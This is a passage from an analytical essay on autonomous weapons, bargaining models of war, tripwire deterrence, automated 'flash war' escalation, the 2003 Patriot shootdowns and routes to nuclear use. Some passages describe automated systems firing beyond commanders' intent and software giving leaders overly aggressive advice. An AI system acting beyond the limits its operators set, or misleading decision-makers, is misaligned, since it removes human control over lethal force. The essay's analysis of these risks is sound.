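If war would make each side lose the equivalent of 20% of the value of what is in dispute, they could still agree on peace unless attacking first gave a side more than a 70% chance of winning. If each would lose only 5%, any chance above 55% would rule out an agreement. This is probably the strongest argument that reducing the losses from war is dangerous, because it holds even when neither side bluffs or lacks information. If losing an army did little harm to either side, a fairly small advantage from surprise could make a crisis unstable.

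The model assumes that each government is a single, careful decision-maker, but real governments are made up of many people who aren't always careful. Nobody can measure p or c precisely for a war over Estonia, either. The arithmetic is still useful for showing which assumptions an argument needs. For example, the argument that robots will lead to more wars by lowering c leaves out why the two sides don't settle.

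### Do robots lure us to war?

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation, applies game theory directly to robotic weapons. It dates from August 2023, but RAND published it only in July 2026. Its author is probably Krystyna Marcinek, a doctoral fellow at RAND's graduate school. The Center for Global Security Research at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory describes her as working on a game-theoretic model of how uncrewed weapons affect the use of force between states.

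The dissertation models two major powers confronting each other over a third country, which is roughly the situation of the United States and Russia over a Baltic state. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting, or raising its political benefit.

All three have a counterpart in the simpler bargaining example, where the challenger holds 0.35 and a war at p = 0.5 and c = 0.2 is worth 0.3. Raising the chance of success to 0.6 or halving the cost makes the war worth 0.4. If the war becomes more politically rewarding, so that leaders value the prize twice as highly, the same cost is only 0.1 of the prize's new value, and the war is again worth 0.4 of it. Any one of these changes would make this challenger prefer war to its present share.

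The dissertation reaches a milder conclusion, that none of the three effects is guaranteed and each would push America's competitors only marginally towards using force against a third country. It doesn't list casualties as a separate effect, though soldiers who die or come home disabled are also an economic loss.

More surprisingly, it advises the United States to favour technology that makes American forces more likely to win and cheaper to mobilise over technology that makes fighting cheaper. The aim is to make America's commitment to the third country more credible. Presumably a rival planning a quick seizure cares most about whether American forces will turn up, and a government is more likely to send them if mobilising is cheap and it expects to win.

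The dissertation also tested the popular version of the argument in a survey of Russians about a proposed military intervention. Robotic technology had no significant effect on support. Moral arguments had the largest effect. If fear of casualties were the main thing holding Russians back, using robots should have made the intervention noticeably more popular.

This survey tested only one scenario in one country, and "no significant effect" can mean an effect too small for the survey to detect. Russians may also be reluctant to tell a pollster what they think of a war. Support in a survey also doesn't show how people will react to being called up, which is what caused trouble for the Russian government in 2022. Still, the result counts against the simple claim that public opinion restrains governments from going to war and that robots will remove that restraint. The survey didn't test whether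 generals or presidents would become bolder because they expected to win.

### Where the violence goes

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, doubts that losses would stay low for long in a war without soldiers. Gartzke (2019) argues in *Blood and robots* that fighting settles disputes because it shows governments which side is stronger and which is willing to suffer more, neither of which they can learn from talking. A battle between robots can show which side is stronger, but it shows much less about willingness to suffer, because each side built its machines to be expendable.

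If one robot army destroys the other, a losing government that cares little about the dispute can give up, but it can also refuse and build more robots. Gartzke compares this with the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. Weeks of one-sided bombing wrecked many of Saddam Hussein's palaces, but his army stayed in Kuwait until a ground offensive drove it out.

The winner then has to stop the loser from rearming, so it attacks the factories. If the losing government still won't give in, the winner can only put more pressure on it by hurting people. Gartzke points to the Second World War, when Britain and the United States invested in heavy bombers partly to avoid another round of trench warfare. Bomber crews could rarely hit factories and other military targets under wartime conditions, and the campaign turned to bombing cities.

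If the weaker side can find no enemy soldiers to kill, it can attack the other country's leaders, supply lines, allies or civilians instead. It may also suspect that an enemy who sends robots doesn't care enough about the war to accept deaths among its own soldiers. In 1993, the forces of the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid killed 18 Americans in Mogadishu, and President Clinton then decided to withdraw US troops. Gartzke thinks opponents of a robot army would look for ways to produce the same effect away from the battlefield.

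He predicts that conflicts will become more frequent but settle less. Rivals might skirmish almost continuously, each expecting the other to back down, and sometimes neither would. He also expects conquest to become more tempting. Occupying a country takes many people, which is one reason rich states largely stopped doing it, but cheap ground robots could do the patrolling. This part of his argument is weaker for now, since robots in Ukraine can stop people from crossing a field but can't search a house or police a town.

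Russia has bombed Ukrainian cities and power stations for years while hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stood within reach at the front, which suggests that a country may attack civilians even when it can attack soldiers. Robot armies also still include more people than Gartzke's argument allows for. The robot that held a Ukrainian position for 45 days depended on operators and workshop staff close behind it, whom the enemy could try to kill. His prediction fits a fully automated force better, because the few remaining staff could work hundreds of kilometres away.

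If Gartzke is right, c in the bargaining model falls much less than it first appears to, because deaths shift from soldiers to civilians in cities. A government that foresaw this would be more hesitant to start a war. The danger is that a government counts only the soldiers it will save, starts a war on that basis, and has its power stations attacked a month later. Those attacks would give it a reason to keep fighting that it didn't have at the start.

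Gartzke also mentions that automation might prevent war if a robot army became too important to risk. Britain and Germany spent enormous sums on battle fleets before 1914 and then kept them mostly in port, because losing them in one afternoon would have been a disaster. This reluctance seems less likely with thousands of cheap ground robots than with a few dozen battleships, but a country that had disbanded most of its infantry might be unwilling to risk its robot force as a whole.

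### Six routes to a major war

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak are more sceptical that AI will cause a major war.

Three of their six routes to war fit the bargaining model closely. AI could shift the balance of power and make leaders think they can win, frighten a rival into attacking before the shift happens, or reduce the human and material losses from aggression. The other three involve mistakes or politics at home. Leaders might start a war to distract people from economic upheaval, a machine might take a military action that nobody intended, or software might give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

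The researchers consider all six unlikely to directly trigger a major war. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. Institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises limit the damage when something goes wrong.

Gartzke and the researchers disagree less than they seem to. He predicts many small clashes, while they doubt that AI would directly cause a big one, and both could be right. They still disagree about how often a small clash grows. Nuclear-armed states have had serious crises and some border fighting without a full-scale war, which is reassuring. But leaders in those crises had time to talk, and a person decided on nearly every attack. A fully automated ground force would remove some of the human oversight that the researchers' argument partly relies on, though nuclear deterrence would still apply.

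Leaders' beliefs about a technology could also matter more than what it can do. In the RAND collection that contains Fearon's chapter, Mueller argues that stability depends on those beliefs, whether or not they are accurate. A president who wrongly thinks a rival's robot army will be unbeatable in two years has the same motive for preventive war as one who is right.

### Soldiers as hostages

Removing soldiers from an army that defends an ally could also leave the ally less safe, because the soldiers' vulnerability may be part of what protects it. During the Cold War, the United States kept roughly 7,000 soldiers in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. They couldn't have held the city against the Soviet army. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that their job was to die if the Soviets attacked, which would make it politically impossible for the United States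 to stay out. Strategists call such a unit a tripwire force. They have often used the same term for NATO's battlegroups in the Baltic states, at least in their early years, when each had only about a thousand soldiers.

If a country stations robots there instead, an attacker could destroy all of them without killing anyone, and the ally's government would have no deaths to explain to its public. Survey experiments suggest that people demand less retaliation for a lost drone than for a lost crew. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) raises the possibility that crewed systems deter better than uncrewed ones.

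Lower losses in war make this more serious, because deterring the attacker then also takes a higher chance that the ally will fight. Suppose an attacker holds 35% of a disputed territory. It has an 80% chance of winning the rest if the defender's ally stays out and a 30% chance if the ally fights. If the attacker expects war to bring losses equal to 20% of the territory's value, a 50% chance that the ally will fight is enough to deter it. If robots cut those losses to 5%, the chance has to be at least 80%. An alliance that replaced its tripwire soldiers with robots while its enemy automated its attacking army could lose credibility just when it needed more.

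However, the theory behind tripwires is weaker than governments' long reliance on it suggests. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue that small forces usually fail to deter, because they can't stop a quick seizure of territory and their deaths don't guarantee reinforcements. Deaths led to withdrawal in Mogadishu and in Beirut, where a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in October 1983 and the marines left within about four months. In June 1950, the United States had only about 500 military advisers in South Korea. They didn't deter the North from invading, but the United States went to war anyway.

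None of these cases is a clean test. Somalia and Lebanon were not treaty allies, and the attackers there were militias rather than a foreign army seizing territory. West Berlin survived the Cold War, but American nuclear weapons and a large army in West Germany backed the garrison, so it is impossible to tell how much the risk to the 7,000 soldiers there contributed.

If Reiter and Poast are right, replacing a small garrison with robots would weaken deterrence less than Schelling's argument implies, and the number and quality of the robots would matter more than whether soldiers' lives were at risk. In the example above, suppose the ally's robots fought well enough to cut the attacker's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5 even if the ally sent nothing else. A 50% chance that the ally would join in fully would then deter the attacker again, despite its low cost of war. An ally might also agree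 to station 5,000 robots on an exposed border where it would never put 5,000 soldiers. RAND's Baltic games also suggest that a force's strength matters, since the force that seemed able to prevent a quick Russian victory had seven brigades, far more than a tripwire.

Robots could also commit an ally to fight in a way soldiers can't. If they are instructed to attack any armoured column that crosses the border, they will do so even if the ally's president has second thoughts. This makes the ally's threat to fight more believable, but only for the first battle, because the president could still accept the loss of the robots and send nothing more. The robots would also attack a column that had crossed by mistake.

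Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that armies keep a significant number of people on the battlefield alongside robots. For an ally's border force, this could combine the robots' firepower with whatever deterrence comes from putting soldiers' lives at risk. But a government would have to tell those soldiers' families that machines could have done much of the work, and that it had sent people partly because an enemy would have to kill them.

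## How opposing machines could escalate without an order

If two automated forces face each other across a border, each with standing instructions for responding to an attack, a false alarm could start an exchange of fire that neither government ordered, even if both had decided against war. Scharre (Foreign Policy, 2018) called this a "flash war", after the sudden crashes that trading software has caused in financial markets.

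### From a stray robot to a battle

Suppose robots from countries A and B patrol opposite banks of a shallow river during a crisis. Both governments want to avoid war, and both have authorised their robots to return fire.

1. One of A's scout robots loses its satellite navigation and drives 200 metres across a ford into B's territory.
2. B's rules treat any armed vehicle that crosses the river and keeps coming as an attack. The nearest robot destroys the scout within seconds.
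3. A's software registers a loss to enemy fire. Under A's rules, its robots may fire at whatever destroyed the scout and at the machines beside it, which could fire next.
4. B's network alerts the neighbouring units, which now need less evidence before they classify a movement as hostile. B's artillery shells the robots that joined in.
5. A's radar traces the shells to guns ten kilometres behind the river, and A's artillery replies.
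6. The first reports reach the two headquarters. Each report describes robots that answered an attack.

Apart from the navigation fault, every machine has worked as intended. Officers on each side approved each type of response months earlier, but nobody worked out how the two sets of rules would interact.

Opposing machines could start an exchange of fire by responding to an attack that never happened. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, list sunlight that software mistakes for a rocket's flame, a sudden move by the enemy, and a malfunction as possible triggers. When swarms are close together, software has a split second to evade or counterattack, and a side that waits may lose its swarm. Altmann and Sauer argue that no army could test such an encounter beforehand. Both belong to a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, and they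 want a ban.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, and Isaac Flanagan want armies to automate quickly, but they see the same danger. In *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), they argue that the side that waits for human approval will lose. They also warn that automatic defences may answer a machine-speed attack in kind, and that within minutes the two sides could be in an exchange that no commander intended. They want commanders to set limits on area, time and targets in advance, and they would leave decisions about escalation to people. At the river, though, nobody decides to escalate, because the escalation comes from the routine targeting and firing that Petraeus and Flanagan would hand over to machines.

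In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said he could imagine thousands of drones fighting at this speed along an entire front several decades from now. A fight between two robot platoons on a river would require much less technology.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. US regulators found that an automated program had made a very large sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within milliseconds, then reacted to the falling price and to one another. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) notes that outside researchers dispute this account and that US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. The analyses agree that trading software at least made the fall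 worse.

Opposing armies resemble competing firms in some important ways. Both keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can test them against each other. Each program can do what its owner wants while together they produce a result that no owner wants. A rival who can predict a program's behaviour can exploit it. At the river, B could send a cheap decoy across to make A's robots fire first, then present A as the aggressor.

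The comparison fails because exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades. During the crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Regulators also introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast, and more than 1,000 of these tripped on one day in August 2015. In war, as Scharre points out, there is no arbiter to call "time out". Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices during the crash, but the destruction of a vehicle cannot be reversed.

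A flash war is also less likely than a flash crash because missiles, unlike contracts, can't be reused. In one 14-second stretch of the 2010 crash, high-frequency traders bought and sold 27,000 contracts, mostly by passing the same ones back and forth. A robot that has fired its missiles has to wait for a truck to bring more.

### When replies grow

A simple model helps to separate the effect of speed from the effect of the rules. Suppose each reply is r times as large as the action it answers, measured in something like missiles fired. Then:

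size of the nth reply = rⁿ × size of the first action

If r is below 1, the exchange dies out. If r is above 1, it grows until someone stops it or the weapons run out. Suppose also that leaders need 30 minutes to learn what is happening and order a halt. The table gives the size of the last reply before that order, where the first action counts as 1.

| Time between replies | Replies in 30 minutes | Last reply if r = 0.8 | Last reply if r = 1.2 |
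|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 | 0.001 | 237 |
| 5 minutes | 6 | 0.26 | 3.0 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| 1 hour | 0 | No reply yet | No reply yet |

If each reply is 1.2 times as large as the action before it (r = 1.2) and replies come every minute, the thirtieth reply comes after half an hour and is about 237 times as large as the first action. If replies come every hour, leaders can act before the first one. If r is 0.8, speed does little harm, because the total fire never exceeds five times the first action, however fast the replies come.

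Speed is therefore most dangerous when the rules already amplify an exchange of fire. It may also raise r, because software with less time to identify an attacker may have to fire at everything that could be the attacker.

The two sides can have different values of r, and the product of the two determines whether the exchange grows or fades. If A replies with 1.5 times what it received and B with 0.6 times, each pair of replies multiplies the violence by 0.9, and the exchange fades. One cautious side can therefore sometimes be enough to stop the escalation.

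Altmann and Sauer describe a harmless version of this on Amazon in 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices and worked out that one program charged 0.998 times the other's price, while the second charged 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised the price by about 27%. A round took about a day, so either seller could easily have stepped in much sooner, but neither was watching.

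A flash war requires both sides to respond quickly. If B's robots reply within a second but A's officers take ten minutes to approve each reply, the two sides make only about six replies in half an hour, and at an r of 1.2 the last is three times as large as the first action. Altmann and Sauer's article includes a similar caveat, that the mechanism wouldn't work against an enemy without autonomous weapons. A fault in one army's software could still do great damage even if the enemy never replied. In Scharre's worst case, a weapon attacks the wrong targets until its magazine is empty, and every other weapon with the same software does the same.

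### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

No two robot armies have faced each other, so the closest evidence comes from automated air defences. The best-documented case is the Patriot, an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. An operator has to authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work much lower, where many more things can be mistaken for a missile.

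During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries hit all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they engaged, but they also shot down two allied aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* puts the loss at 02:48 local time on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot's crew believed their battery was the target. The Tornado's identification equipment should have marked it as friendly, but it had failed, probably because of a power loss that the aircrew couldn't see (FlightGlobal, 2004). The Patriot's operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They had less than a minute to decide, according to FlightGlobal, and authorised the launch that killed both men in the Tornado.

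The US military's investigation found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the battery had followed its self-defence rules, but it criticised the rules of engagement, the training and the way the Patriot classified targets. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the inquiry's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

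Within two days of this, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, but nobody was hurt. This incident most resembles the start of a flash war, because a machine threatened the wrong target and the pilot fired in self-defence.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until someone returned them to "ready". On 2 April, a battalion's screens showed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that Patriot radars placed close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, one fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic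 missile, instead found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed its pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He had warned about over-reliance on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

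The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. SpaceNews reported that the panel also concluded the Patriots had too much autonomy. *Machine Failing* traces the trouble to the 1980s, when the Army and its contractor Raytheon left most testing by soldiers until it was too late to change the design.

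The fault was unlikely in any one encounter, but allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the board estimated that Patriots had millions of chances to mistake one for a target. Similarly, if a robot force at a border classifies 100,000 contacts a day and wrongly reports an attack once in a million, it will have a false alarm about every ten days. In a long stand-off, one side's robots would probably fire by mistake eventually, and how far the fighting escalated would depend on the rules for responding.

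None of the 2003 incidents spread. Operators quickly regained control after each one. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriots' authority to fire even in self-defence, and there were no more launches. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have kept repeating the Tornado mistake. The Air Force could also stop the shooting because the aircraft and the batteries were on the same side, whereas no headquarters commands both A's and B's robots at the river.

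### Ammunition and cautious rules

Ground robots carry limited ammunition, so their violence can't grow forever as it can in the model. Suppose A and B each have 30 robots at the river with six missiles apiece, or 180 missiles a side. The first action is one missile, r is 1.2 and replies come every minute. If we ignore losses, which would end the battle sooner, the two platoons fire all 360 missiles and run out in the 24th minute, before their leaders can act.

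Range also limits the battle, because a robot with a machine gun or an anti-tank missile can hit only what is within a few kilometres. A clash therefore spreads mainly when artillery, aerial drones or neighbouring units join in. An army could let its robots return fire automatically but require an officer's order for every artillery shot. That would interrupt the river sequence at its fourth step, but the army would lose some of the speed it wants from automation.

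An army can also write rules that limit an exchange of fire. For example, each robot could be told to fire only at the machine that shot at it, then pull back 500 metres. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives two reasons to expect such caution. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders don't like to limit their options when a conflict might escalate. But he was writing mainly about nuclear forces, where generals are most careful, and he says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the argument. The Army also wanted the Patriot to work, but still sent it to war with faults it knew about.

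Cautious rules are also hard to write because the two sides may measure damage differently. If each side loses one robot, A may consider the exchange even, while B considers its own loss greater because its robot had the only radar covering the ford. If both sides try to match the other's last action exactly but overestimate their own damage by 20%, each response is 20% larger than the action it answers, so r is 1.2. A government that expects an attack may also loosen its rules in a crisis, when a false alarm would do the most harm.

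### Machines that don't panic

Robots don't panic, get tired or avenge a friend. They also don't need to save themselves, so an army could tell them to wait before returning fire. A soldier under fire can't reasonably wait a minute to see whether the shooting was a mistake, but a robot can, and at worst the army loses the robot. In the model, when r is 1.2, a five-minute wait before each reply cuts the last reply from 237 times the size of the first action to three times. This ability to wait is probably the best reason to think that robots could make a border safer than soldiers do. But the army would have to accept the losses, and an army that automated in order to shoot first may refuse.

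Machines that lack emotion can also lack suspicion. A human sentry who sees an enemy robot driving in circles may guess that it has broken down. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that autonomous systems are worse than people at reading such signals. Their programmers often design them to decide fast and exploit openings, so they may escalate where a person would not. RAND also saw inadvertent escalation in a wargame with such systems.

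Sacks nevertheless thinks that an automatic response can be stabilising. His example is a naval blockade whose weapons will fire on any ship that comes within a set distance. It is most stable if the weapons reliably do what the defender has announced and the attacker believes they will, because neither side then has to guess how a frightened captain will behave. If the weapons are unpredictable and the warning is unclear, both sides have to act without knowing whether the weapons will fire.

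A river could serve as the same kind of line, since both sides can see it. But a line both sides understand deters only deliberate crossings. A's lost scout would still drive into the river, and B's robots would respond as B had promised.

### Calling it an accident

Even after a clash, leaders can treat it as a mistake or decide that the loss does not justify retaliation. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan protested but did not fire back, and it probably helped that the missile killed nobody. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Leaders might similarly choose not to retaliate over the loss of a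 few robots.

Leaders have sometimes held back even after many deaths. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* describes one possible cause. The ship's Aegis combat system may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy plane that was landing. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have heard that the aircraft was descending towards them. Iran called the shootdown deliberate but didn't widen the war, and it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq later that month.

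In each of these cases, the shooting stopped after the first incident, and leaders had hours or days to think before responding. In a flash war, the other side's machines would fire back before anyone could apologise. Leaders would also have reason to doubt an apology, because a government planning to seize territory quickly could call its first move a malfunction.

The excuse of a software fault also becomes less believable as the shooting goes on. In the missile example, the two platoons have fired about ten missiles between them after five minutes, and a government could still plausibly use that excuse. After 24 minutes they have fired all 360, and generals on both sides are probably asking for permission to send reinforcements.

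## How a fast conventional war could lead to nuclear use

Nuclear war becomes a danger when leaders think a nuclear weapon could prevent something worse than the consequences of using it. A battle like the one at the river might not create that danger, even if it destroyed every robot on both banks. Leaders might consider nuclear use worthwhile because their army is collapsing, because an enemy has nearly finished seizing territory, or because conventional attacks are hitting systems that their nuclear forces need. They might also have delegated the decision to a subordinate or a computer beforehand. One war could involve all four routes to nuclear use, but each rests on different assumptions, so evidence against one does little to refute the others.

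### What governments have said they would do

Governments publish nuclear policies partly to frighten their enemies, so the policies are only a rough guide to how a government would behave. They do show which options it has kept open.

| Whose policy | Date | Position on using nuclear weapons first |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | November 2024 | Allows it against a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
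| China | Pledge of 1964, repeated in a white paper of November 2025 | Rules it out "at any time and under any circumstances" |
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 | Allows it in "extreme circumstances" to defend the vital interests of the country, its allies or its partners |
| NATO | Strategic Concept of June 2022 | Does not rule it out, but describes the circumstances for any use as "extremely remote" |

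In 2024, Russia lowered its stated threshold for nuclear use from a conventional attack that endangers the existence of the state to one that threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Russia counts the Ukrainian regions it has annexed as its own territory. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) write in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that the new policy also puts more emphasis on "aerospace attacks" and explicitly includes drones. That wording covers things that fly, so ground robots crossing the border would fall under the more general language about sovereignty and territory.

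The American review dates from the Biden administration. The Trump administration's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 gives little detail about when a president would use nuclear weapons. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) reports that almost all Chinese analysts trust China's pledge. Foreign officials are more sceptical, and some doubt that China would keep it after conventional attacks on its nuclear forces.

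If governments follow these policies, Russia or a nuclear-armed NATO member could respond to a rapid conventional defeat with nuclear weapons, but China would not.

### An army that collapses within days

In one possible scenario, one country's robots break through another's front and destroy a hundred vehicles a day. By the time the losing government learns the scale of the defeat, it has no reserves left to restore the line. Other countries offer to mediate, but arranging a ceasefire would take longer than the army can hold out. The government then threatens to use a nuclear weapon, or uses one, to force a halt.

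Laird's RAND commentary contains the core of this argument, the fear of losing at machine speed. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, share the concern and add that a government might fall so far behind events that it couldn't even tell a defeat was coming. A rough formula shows why the pace matters:

days before the threshold = losses the state can bear / losses per day

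A government that would consider using nuclear weapons after losing 400 vehicles would reach that point in 20 days if it lost 20 a day, but in 4 days if it lost 100 a day. In the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the UN Security Council called for a ceasefire 16 days after the fighting began. A call at that pace would come 4 days before the government reached that point in the slower war, but 12 days after it in the faster one. Frightened governments can act more quickly, though. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, agreed to stop fighting on the fourth day of their clash in May 2025.

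Automated forces could also make it harder to arrange a halt to the fighting. Suppose the losing side holds its fire for an hour to show that it wants to talk. Laird points out that weapons programmed to exploit every opening may attack during the pause. They could also misclassify a show of resolve as preparation for a strike. Commanders could program a response to an agreed ceasefire signal, but one-sided gestures of restraint are harder to define in advance.

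This route assumes that a government would react to losing vehicles much as it would to losing its country, which is doubtful. A state that loses 400 robots may still control the same territory, and it has no dead crews to explain. President Trump's restraint after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019 suggests that leaders can accept the loss of machines, though that case involved a single drone rather than an army. The pressure to use nuclear weapons probably depends on what the loss leaves exposed.

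| What the state has lost | What has changed | Likely pressure to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, while the front holds | Factories have to replace them | Low |
| Robots, with no other force behind them | The enemy can drive to the next city | Grows as the enemy nears something vital |
| Territory it had occupied | Its aims in the war are failing | Uncertain; Russia held back in 2022 |
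| Part of its own territory | The enemy is inside the country | Higher, but Russia held back in 2024 |
| Systems that its nuclear forces need | It may become unable to retaliate | Probably highest |

In early September 2022, the Russian front in Ukraine's Kharkiv region collapsed, and Ukraine retook thousands of square kilometres within days. Russia responded by calling up reservists, announcing the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, and making nuclear threats that it did not carry out. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that US intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russian lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. In November 2022, Russia withdrew from the southern city of Kherson in fairly good order, so the collapse considered in that estimate did not happen.

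Russia also didn't use nuclear weapons when it lost some of its own territory. Ukraine invaded the Kursk region in August 2024 and took roughly 1,000 square kilometres. Russia spent about eight months driving most of the Ukrainians out with conventional forces. But the invasion never threatened Moscow or the Russian army as a whole, so it is weak evidence of how Russia would respond if NATO destroyed that army in a week.

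Russia's mobilisation in 2022 also shows a possible danger of full automation. When its front broke, Russia could refill it with people, even badly trained ones. A country that had disbanded most of its infantry and then lost its robots would have fewer conventional options, unless its factories could replace the machines within days.

Horowitz (2026) doubts that rapid defeat alone would undermine nuclear deterrence. Nuclear planners already prepare for wars that go badly and leave little time. Better sensors might also calm a losing government by showing that the enemy has stopped at a river and isn't heading for the capital. They would help only if the enemy really had stopped and the government still trusted its sensors.

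### Seizing territory before anyone can respond

A government that is winning can also create nuclear danger. Suppose an attacker can take a border province in three days, while the defender's allies need ten days to arrive. The attacker can seize the province before they arrive, then threaten nuclear use against anyone who tries to take it back. A defender that foresees this has a reason to threaten nuclear use much earlier, perhaps as soon as the first column crosses the border.

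India's plan for a faster conventional attack, which did not involve automated forces, helped lead Pakistan to threaten earlier nuclear use. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the Indian army took about three weeks to move its heavy forces to the border, which gave Pakistan time to prepare and foreign diplomats time to intervene. Indian officers then developed an idea known as Cold Start, in which the army would attack within days and take only shallow strips of territory, hoping to stay below Pakistan's nuclear threshold. Pakistan responded by developing the Nasr, a short-range missile for nuclear use against advancing troops, and first tested it in 2011.

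Pakistan's Nasr missile has a range of only about 60 km, so its launchers have to be fairly close to the fighting. A column moving at 30 km an hour could cover that distance in two hours if nothing stopped it. Pakistan would then have to withdraw the missiles, fire them or risk losing them. Real advances are much slower, but leaders might not want to rely on that.

According to Grauer's *Article Review 137* (2020), Horowitz argues in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that the speed of autonomous weapons could create an incentive to strike first, but that uncertainty could weaken it. A government may not know how reliable its own weapons are or how the enemy's are programmed to respond. Experience would gradually reduce doubts about a state's own weapons, but the enemy would still keep its programming secret. In remarks summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz also warns that fighting at machine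 speed can hasten defeat as well as victory.

Nuclear weapons may deter the seizure however fast the attacker is. If the territory is worth 1 to the attacker and nuclear retaliation would cost it 20, attacking pays only if

chance of nuclear retaliation < 1 / 20

Speed doesn't appear in this formula. A government faces the same missiles whether it conquers a province in three days or three months. Speed matters only if it makes retaliation less likely, for example by cutting the chance from 10% to 3%. It could do so because, once the attacker holds the province, a nuclear threat has to make it leave rather than deter it from invading. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that it is harder to make such a threat work, because leaders who comply will visibly have given in.

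Nuclear deterrence may also leave room for smaller wars. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely but limited war more likely, as *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* recounts. A government might seize a province because it expects the other side to be too afraid of a nuclear exchange to respond.

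The defender can also retake the territory without using nuclear weapons. In 1999, Pakistani forces occupied mountain positions near the town of Kargil, on India's side of the dividing line in Kashmir. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Pakistan hoped its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the seizure. India instead retook many of the positions with infantry, artillery and aircraft, without crossing the line. Pakistan withdrew under military and American pressure. This option requires conventional forces close enough to respond. In the Baltic wargames, NATO needed a long build-up before it could counterattack, which would give Russia more time to make nuclear threats.

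### Conventional attacks on nuclear systems

Conventional fighting can threaten nuclear forces even when neither side intends it to. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), the political scientist Barry Posen examined a possible war on NATO's northern flank, where Western navies hunting Soviet attack submarines would have entered waters that also hid submarines carrying nuclear missiles. His book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) extended the argument to land and air warfare. Posen expected ordinary military operations to create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even without an accident or any wish to go nuclear.

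James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, calls the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, warns that conventional weapons can increasingly threaten dual-use command and warning systems in space or far from the battlefield. With his co-authors, he identifies three ways an American conventional campaign could make Russia or China fear for its nuclear forces:

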